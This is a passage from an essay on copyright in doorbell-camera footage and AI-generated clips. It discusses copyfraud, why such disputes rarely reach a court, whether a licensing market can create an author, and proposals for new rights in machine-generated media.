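Jason Mazzone argues that the law's incentives favor false claims to public-domain works. The Copyright Act provides no civil penalty for such a claim, and although it can be a crime, he counted only eight prosecutions from 1999 to 2002. Anyone who copies a protected work, however, risks heavy damages, and no official register lists the works that are free to use. Many people therefore pay or leave the material out, so the public domain is used less even though it is legally as large as before. Mazzone wanted Congress to let people sue over false claims, reward those who expose them, and create a register of free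 works.

These remedies work better for a text that is clearly free of copyright, such as the Constitution, than for a doorbell clip. An official would have to decide whether the van clip has an author before listing it as a free work, and an agency that claims copyright in the clip may sincerely believe that the householder is its author. A doubtful claim can deter a cautious user as much as a false one, but it is harder to punish. Claims to clips made from a prompt alone are easier to challenge, since the US Copyright Office has said that such clips have no copyright.

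Even people who can identify a false claim may have no remedy. *Jason Mazzone on Copyfraud and the Lawsuit Against Getty Images* (2019) discusses a suit by customers who said they had paid Getty for pictures that were free to use. To prove fraud, they would have to show that Getty had intentionally misled them about owning copyrights. Mazzone thought the court might still find that Congress had provided no remedy.

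### Why the question seldom reaches a judge

A court ruling on doorbell footage would help every newsroom, agency and householder, but the parties would have to pay for the case. As Gibson points out, when someone wins on fair use, most of the benefit goes to others. An agency also has a reason to avoid a ruling, because if it sued over one doorbell clip and lost, every similar clip in its library would become harder to sell. It does better to collect from the people who pay and drop its claim against anyone who contests it.

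Claimants can stop an opponent from getting a ruling by promising not to sue. In *Already v. Nike* (2013), Nike sued a small shoe company for trademark infringement, and the company responded by asking the court to cancel the trademark. Nike then promised never to sue over the company's existing designs or similar ones, and the Supreme Court held that this left nothing to decide. Mementum Labs gave a similar promise to one of the companies behind Steal a Brainrot, so it may also avoid a ruling on whether anyone owns its AI-generated character.

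Most cases settle, and usually the settlement ends the matter and its terms stay private. Judges can sometimes rule despite a settlement. After PETA and David Slater settled their case over a macaque's photographs, they asked the court to drop the appeal, but it ruled anyway, partly to stop litigants from choosing which precedents survive.

Confidential contracts also hide how the industry behaves. *Privatizing Copyright* reconstructs agreements between platforms and rights holders from court filings, news reports and leaked documents, because the agreements forbid disclosure. It finds terms that take away users' ability to rely on fair use. The evidence judges do see is likely to be lopsided because, as Gibson observes, owners have good reason to advertise the licences they sell, while people who rely on fair use often keep quiet.

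Some contracts send disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker's ruling binds only the parties. Some forbid the buyer to question the seller's copyright. *Saturday Evening Post v. Rumbleseat Press* (1987) involved a licence with both terms, under which Rumbleseat made porcelain dolls based on Norman Rockwell's illustrations. A federal appeals court held that an arbitrator could decide whether a copyright was valid, and refused to treat the no-challenge clause as automatically void.

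Patent law is less willing than copyright law to enforce a licensee's promise not to challenge the right being licensed. In *Lear v. Adkins* (1969), the Supreme Court let a licensee challenge a patent because licensees may be the only people with enough money at stake to do so. The same reasoning fits footage, since a broadcaster that buys hundreds of doorbell clips a year has more reason to test their copyright status than a person who reposts one. It isn't known how common no-challenge clauses are in footage licences.

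YouTube keeps even more disputes out of court. Its 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025 led to roughly a hundred lawsuits at most. A case that reaches a judge may still end without a ruling on authorship, because the court can assume that the clip has a copyright and decide that the defendant's use was fair, which is quicker if the facts are clear.

The law on AI-generated work has moved faster because the Copyright Office refused to register particular pictures, which gave Stephen Thaler and Jason Allen an official decision to challenge. The owner of a doorbell camera could do the same by applying to register an unedited clip, stating that a motion sensor started the recording, and suing if the Office refused. The application would cost less than $100, but the lawsuit would cost far more, and she would gain little from winning. A news organisation or a university law clinic would have a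 better reason to pay for it.

### Can a market create an author?

Licensing can affect fair use, but it probably can't give an author to footage that legally has none. The fair use test considers the market for a "copyrighted work", so a judge must at least assume a copyright exists before the market matters. Gibson limits his theory in this way, attributing growth in the kinds of work that copyright covers to decisions by courts and legislatures.

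The best evidence comes from *Feist*, the telephone directory case. Before copying any listings, Feist offered to pay each of the eleven telephone companies in its part of Kansas for the right to use them. Ten agreed, but Rural refused, and sued when Feist used its listings anyway. The Supreme Court found no copyright in the listings, even though almost every company in the area had been willing to license theirs.

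In patent law, if competitors have paid for licences, a court may treat this as evidence that the invention wasn't obvious, and so that the patent is valid. Copyright law has no similar rule for creativity. Contracts and credits can help show which of several people is the author, for example whether two writers intended to share authorship of a script, but only if somebody made creative choices.

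Licensing can still raise the risk for a newsroom while authorship is uncertain. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an American judge would find that the van clip has an author. If the newsroom has an 80% chance of winning on fair use, its chance of losing the case is 6%. If a growing market in doorbell clips cuts its chance of winning on fair use to 20%, its chance of losing the case rises to 24%. However many licences people buy, that risk can't exceed 30%, because the newsroom wins if the clip has no author.

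A market may influence Congress more than it influences judges. Photographers were selling pictures for years before Congress added photographs to the Copyright Act in 1865, and the record industry was decades old when federal copyright first covered sound recordings in 1972. Companies that have paid for AI-generated footage, or built libraries of it, could ask Congress to protect that footage too.

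### Would a new right settle it?

A legislature could create rights in machine-generated media instead of waiting for the courts. Some proposals would extend copyright. The lawyers Ryan Abbott and Elizabeth Rothman, for example, would recognise an AI system as the author and let a person or company hold the rights. Other proposals would create a separate right, usually shorter than copyright, similar to the one that Britain and the European Union give film recordings, which need not be creative.

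Since 2023, Ukraine's copyright law has given 25 years' protection to material that a computer program generates without a human author. The right can belong to the program's owner or to a licensed user. This makes clear that a generated clip can have an owner, but the AI company and its customer may still need to agree by contract which of them owns it.

The US Copyright Office rejected a new right in its January 2025 report. It thought existing law was enough, found that nobody had made the case for further protection, and worried that protecting large amounts of quickly generated material could harm human authors. Supporters of a new right would therefore have to persuade Congress without the Office's backing.

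*The algorithmic muse and the public domain* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It treats the public domain as the normal condition of creative material and copyright as an exception, so people who want a new right must show that the public would benefit. It argues that they can't. Copyright rewards people for creating expression, whereas the user of a model contributes an instruction and the model's calculations produce the expression. The paper predicts that protecting raw output would stop people from building on an enormous amount of material.

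That argument is strong for clips that cost almost nothing to make. It is weaker for a studio that spends heavily on generating and choosing shots, though the studio often has copyright in the finished film. Any new right could also affect how much material people create for models to learn from. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) describes an economic model in which protection for AI output and the rules on training data jointly shape the incentives of artists and AI companies, so changing one without the other could have unexpected results.

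Europe's experience with databases is discouraging. In 1996 the EU created a special right for companies that invest in databases, hoping to encourage them to make more. A 2005 European Commission review found no proven effect on production. The right also brought years of litigation over which investments counted. A right for generated video would raise similar questions, such as whether a two-line prompt was enough to qualify, and courts would take time to settle them.

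The case for a new right is even weaker for automatic cameras, since people buy them for security and would buy them without it. LoMonte and Reed want the legal system to clarify who owns the footage because they think disputes are inevitable. Congress could do that without creating an owner, by declaring that unedited footage from a sensor-operated camera has no copyright. Householders could still charge for access to the file.

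### Evidence that would change the answer

If Merges's optimism applies to this footage, deals should become cheaper and disputes rarer as agencies and newsrooms gain experience, which figures from the agencies could show. It would be evidence against his view if rival agencies kept selling the same clips, or if buyers kept ending up in court over permissions they thought they had.

Gibson's theory predicts that judges will increasingly cite sales of short clips when they reject fair use. The evidence so far is mixed. In the Jukin Media case, the judge treated harm to the market as neutral even though Jukin's business was selling licences. In *Richardson v. Townsquare Media*, the appeals judges were more concerned about lost sales. Several rulings that refused to count low-priced licences would seriously weaken the theory. No American court appears to have held that a clip had an author because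 the industry licensed it as if it did. Even one such ruling would show that markets can influence authorship more than *Feist* suggests.

The most useful evidence would come after the first clear ruling that an unedited doorbell clip has no copyright. Keeley, a lawyer who advised both houses of Congress on copyright, writes that the licensing question for AI training would end the day the Supreme Court held that developers generally don't need licences. Licensing of doorbell footage might continue after such a ruling, because buyers also pay for the original file, proof that it is genuine and a promise to cover their losses.

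Researchers could compare what newsrooms paid before and after such a ruling, especially for clips that were already public. If payments continued, they were probably never for copyright, and judges would have little reason to treat them as evidence of a copyright market. If payments fell sharply, newsrooms had mainly been paying to avoid a claim the law didn't support, as Mazzone would expect.
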